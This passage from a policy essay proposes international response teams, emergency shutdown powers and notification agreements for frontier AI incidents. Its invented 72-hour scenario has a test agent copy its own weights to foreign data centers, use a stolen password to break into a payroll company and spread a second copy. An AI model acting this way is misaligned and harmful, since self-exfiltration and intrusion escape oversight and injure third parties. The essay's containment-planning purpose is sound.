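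The response team needs the logs most urgently, because they show what the agent did, which passwords it used and where it went next. The team rarely needs its own copy of the model's weights. It can usually reproduce the behavior by running the model under supervision on the developer's machines, which avoids creating another copy that could be stolen. If a model has copied itself, the team also needs access to data centers to check which machines ran the copy and whether it spread further.

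Developers have already granted outsiders fairly deep access. In October 2026, Anthropic let six METR researchers see roughly as much as its own risk assessors can, Lin writes. METR may publish its findings without the company's approval, but Anthropic can make it withhold certain information, such as customer data and details of the model's architecture. A response team could use similar terms but would need an exception for emergencies, because a victim abroad may need to know a detail that the company wants to withhold from publication.

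### Orders, secrets and money

The international team should advise on shutdowns, and an authority in the country where the machines are should order them. Few governments would give foreigners the power to order a shutdown, and a mistaken order could cut off a hospital or a bank.

Most countries would have to create this power first. Wilkinson and colleagues recommend emergency powers that begin automatically when a defined trigger occurs. The authority could then demand data quickly and temporarily restrict a company's operations, subject to court review. Automatic activation saves time, but the trial of escalation criteria suggests people will often disagree about whether a trigger has occurred. It would be safer for the trigger to give the authority immediate access to information, but for any shutdown to require a named official's approval. The shutdown order could lapse after 72 hours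 unless a court renewed it.

An order also achieves nothing if the developer cannot carry it out. Wilkinson and colleagues want developers to build in two controls: a "kill switch" that stops or pauses a system, and a circuit breaker that is triggered when the model produces a particular kind of dangerous output. The team could ask developers to demonstrate both in an exercise before any incident occurs.

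To protect its secrets, a developer should be able to reject an expert who works for a competitor, but not the whole team. Team members can read logs on the developer's own screens and take away only what the response requires. A warning to other companies has to include the traces an agent leaves behind, but it seldom has to explain how someone got around a model's safeguards.

The Future Society suggests that trusted intermediaries collect reports and share them anonymously, as similar centers already do in cybersecurity. Anonymity would protect AI developers less than it protects banks, because there are thousands of banks but perhaps five companies that make models capable of a particular attack. Engineers at those companies could easily guess which one had the incident.

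Keeping a team ready need not cost much. Having one person on duty at all times means covering 168 hours a week, which takes about five full-time employees, allowing for holidays and illness. If the institutes in Britain, Japan and the United States each covered eight hours a day, mostly during their own working hours, each would need only about two employees. Members could pay for their own experts, as countries in the nuclear assistance register do, and contribute to a small fund for travel and equipment.

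A yearly fee on all large developers would fund the team without penalizing those that report incidents. Billing the developer for each response would be fair in one sense, since its product caused the incident, but it would discourage companies from reporting.

### China and models that anyone can download

Wilkinson and colleagues argue that China cannot accept outside access to confidential weights and training processes, and that the United States sees no reason to bind its companies through international agreements. They therefore propose starting with countries that already trust each other, such as members of the EU, the G7 or the Five Eyes intelligence partnership. A Just Security article calls for including China in the network from the beginning.

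Both could be right about different tasks. China can send and receive warnings about incidents without admitting anyone to its laboratories. It is much harder to imagine Chinese experts reading an American developer's logs, or the reverse. An allied team with a Chinese contact point would leave a lot out, but it would not have to wait for the two governments to trust each other. Wilkinson and colleagues suggest that middle powers offer neutral meeting places and shared laboratories for analyzing evidence. Both sides might accept a laboratory in Singapore or Switzerland.

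Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are a harder problem. Alibaba said in August that people had downloaded its Qwen models more than 3 billion times in six months. Metreweli called the release of a model "a one-way door", because nobody can recall the copies. If one of these models helps cause an incident, its developer may have no logs, no way to shut it down and no knowledge of the incident. The first report will probably come from a victim or a cloud company, which is another reason for the team to take calls from the public.

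The team could still ask websites to stop offering a dangerous version, tell cloud companies how to recognize it, and help likely victims defend themselves. This is closer to the work of a CSIRT than to shutting down an agent. Chinese cooperation would be most useful before release, when the developer can still fix the model. After release, the Chinese government has little more control over the copies than anyone else.

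### An invented incident, from hour 0 to hour 72

Suppose a British developer is testing an agent. At 9 a.m. on a Monday in winter, the developer's security staff conclude that the agent has copied its own weights to rented machines in a Japanese data center. The copy is running there and has used a stolen password to enter the systems of a payroll company in Brazil. It is 6 p.m. in Tokyo and 6 a.m. in Brasília.

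The three countries have a notification agreement, and Britain and Japan belong to an allied response team. Each country has an authority with emergency powers. This assumption overstates Britain's current powers, since its AI Security Institute cannot compel companies today.

| Hours | Developer | National authorities | Team |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 to 1 | Stops the test, cancels the agent's passwords, saves its logs and calls the British authority | Britain takes the call and alerts the team | The duty officer joins the call |
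| 1 to 3 | Names the rented machines and the stolen account | Britain calls Japan and Brazil; Brazil calls the payroll company | Chooses five experts and checks them for conflicts of interest |
| 3 to 6 | Lets the team read the logs | Japan orders the data center to disconnect the machines from the internet but leave them switched on | Advises Japan on saving the contents of the machines' memory, which a shutdown would erase |
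| 6 to 24 | Looks for other agents that behaved the same way; sends a short written report | Brazil helps the payroll company to change its passwords; Britain warns other developers | Compares evidence from all three countries and discovers a second copy in Canada |
| 24 to 48 | Tries to reproduce the behavior | Canada isolates the second copy; Britain forbids the developer to restart the test | Examines the Canadian machines and sends every member a list of traces to look for |
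| 48 to 72 | Sends a fuller report and proposes repairs | Japan and Canada save sealed evidence, then supervise deletion; Britain reviews its ban | Reports what it knows, what it suspects and what it could not establish |

The developer takes the first and fastest steps alone, and national authorities give every order. The team contributes most by finding the second copy. The British developer could not inspect the Japanese machines, and the Japanese data center did not know what to look for. Combining their evidence may be the best reason to have an international team.

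Just Security's exchange period of 24 to 48 hours would be too slow for the first warning. If the developer took 72 hours to report and Britain took another 48 to share the data, Japan would hear on Saturday morning, 120 hours after the discovery. Even if each step took 24 hours, the warning would not arrive until Wednesday. Someone with a connection of ten gigabits a second could send another copy of one terabyte of weights in about 13 minutes. An agreement should therefore require a telephone call within an hour or two and allow 24 to 48 hours for sending the detailed data.

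The response would go much worse if the second copy were in a country outside the agreement. The team might find it on the first day, but nobody could order the local data center to disconnect it. Britain could ask the cloud company to act voluntarily, and the company might well agree if the agent had paid with a stolen card. If the company refused, diplomats would have to persuade a government that had never discussed such a request.

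### Why governments and companies might refuse

Many governments will not let foreigners into a leading AI laboratory, especially one that does military work. This objection is largely right, but in the hypothetical incident nobody from abroad enters the developer's building. British staff could collect the evidence there while foreign experts worked in Japan and Canada or helped from home. Other governments would then have to trust the British staff's account, and they might not if the incident had harmed their own citizens. Sharing a sealed copy of the logs with one trusted foreign institute would help.

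The Future Society's experts raised another concern, that the institutes would lose their voluntary access to models if they took part in enforcement. The usual answer is to let the institutes advise and let regulators give orders. The separation would be incomplete, because a company would know that an institute's advice could lead to an order within hours. Governments could make it more convincing by barring regulators from using what the team learns to fine the company, as long as regulators could still gather the same evidence themselves. Some companies would probably become more guarded anyway, but if the institutes stayed out of emergencies to keep their access, they could do little to help with serious incidents.

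The shortage of experts may be the most serious practical difficulty. Many of the people who best understand frontier models work for the companies that make them. A roster could draw on universities, nonprofits, security firms and retired staff. It could also borrow engineers from one developer to help the victims of another, though those engineers should not enter a competitor's systems. But several developers found similar incidents within weeks of each other in summer 2026, and if that happened again, every company would want its own people back at once. So the roster should count only experts whose employers have promised in writing to release them.

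A team might also arrive after a model has spread beyond reach. If the model is small and open-weight, there may be nothing left to contain, and the work becomes ordinary cyber defense. But a very large model needs expensive machines to run, and most of them are in data centers whose owners can look for it. The team would have a reasonable chance of finding a few copies in the first days. After some weeks, thieves could have hidden the weights on ordinary disks, where no search would find them until somebody ran the model again.

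### How the designs compare

The times in the table are rough estimates. The one for notification agreements follows Just Security, which thinks they could start within months.

| Design | Time to set up | Authority | Likely members |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Notification agreement or hotline | Months, if both sides agree on what to report | A duty to warn; no power over companies | Any two governments, including the United States and China |
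| Network exchanging incident data | About a year | A duty to share data, if members accept a binding rule | Existing institutes; China's place is uncertain |
| Allied response team | One to two years | Advice, and entry by invitation | EU, G7 or Five Eyes countries, with partners such as Singapore |
| Institutes with formal crisis roles | One to three years, where new laws are necessary | Potentially strong, but only at home | Each country decides for itself |
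| Emergency preparedness agreements | Two years or more | Promises about each country's own rules | Countries with an AI authority, perhaps including China |
| Agency modeled on the IAEA | Four years or more | Inspections, if states allow them | Many countries with weak powers, or few with strong ones |

These designs mostly complement each other. A hotline gets the warning to the right country, an allied team works out what has happened, and a national authority with crisis powers makes the company act. Governments can set up the hotline and the team first because neither requires them to give up much control.

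The domestic powers will take longer to establish, but they matter more. Without them, the experts in the invented incident could tell Japan exactly which machines to disconnect, but Japan could only ask the data center's owner to do it. An international agency would do little to fix that in its first years. It would be more useful for checking whether countries kept their commitments, which won't be needed until they have made some.
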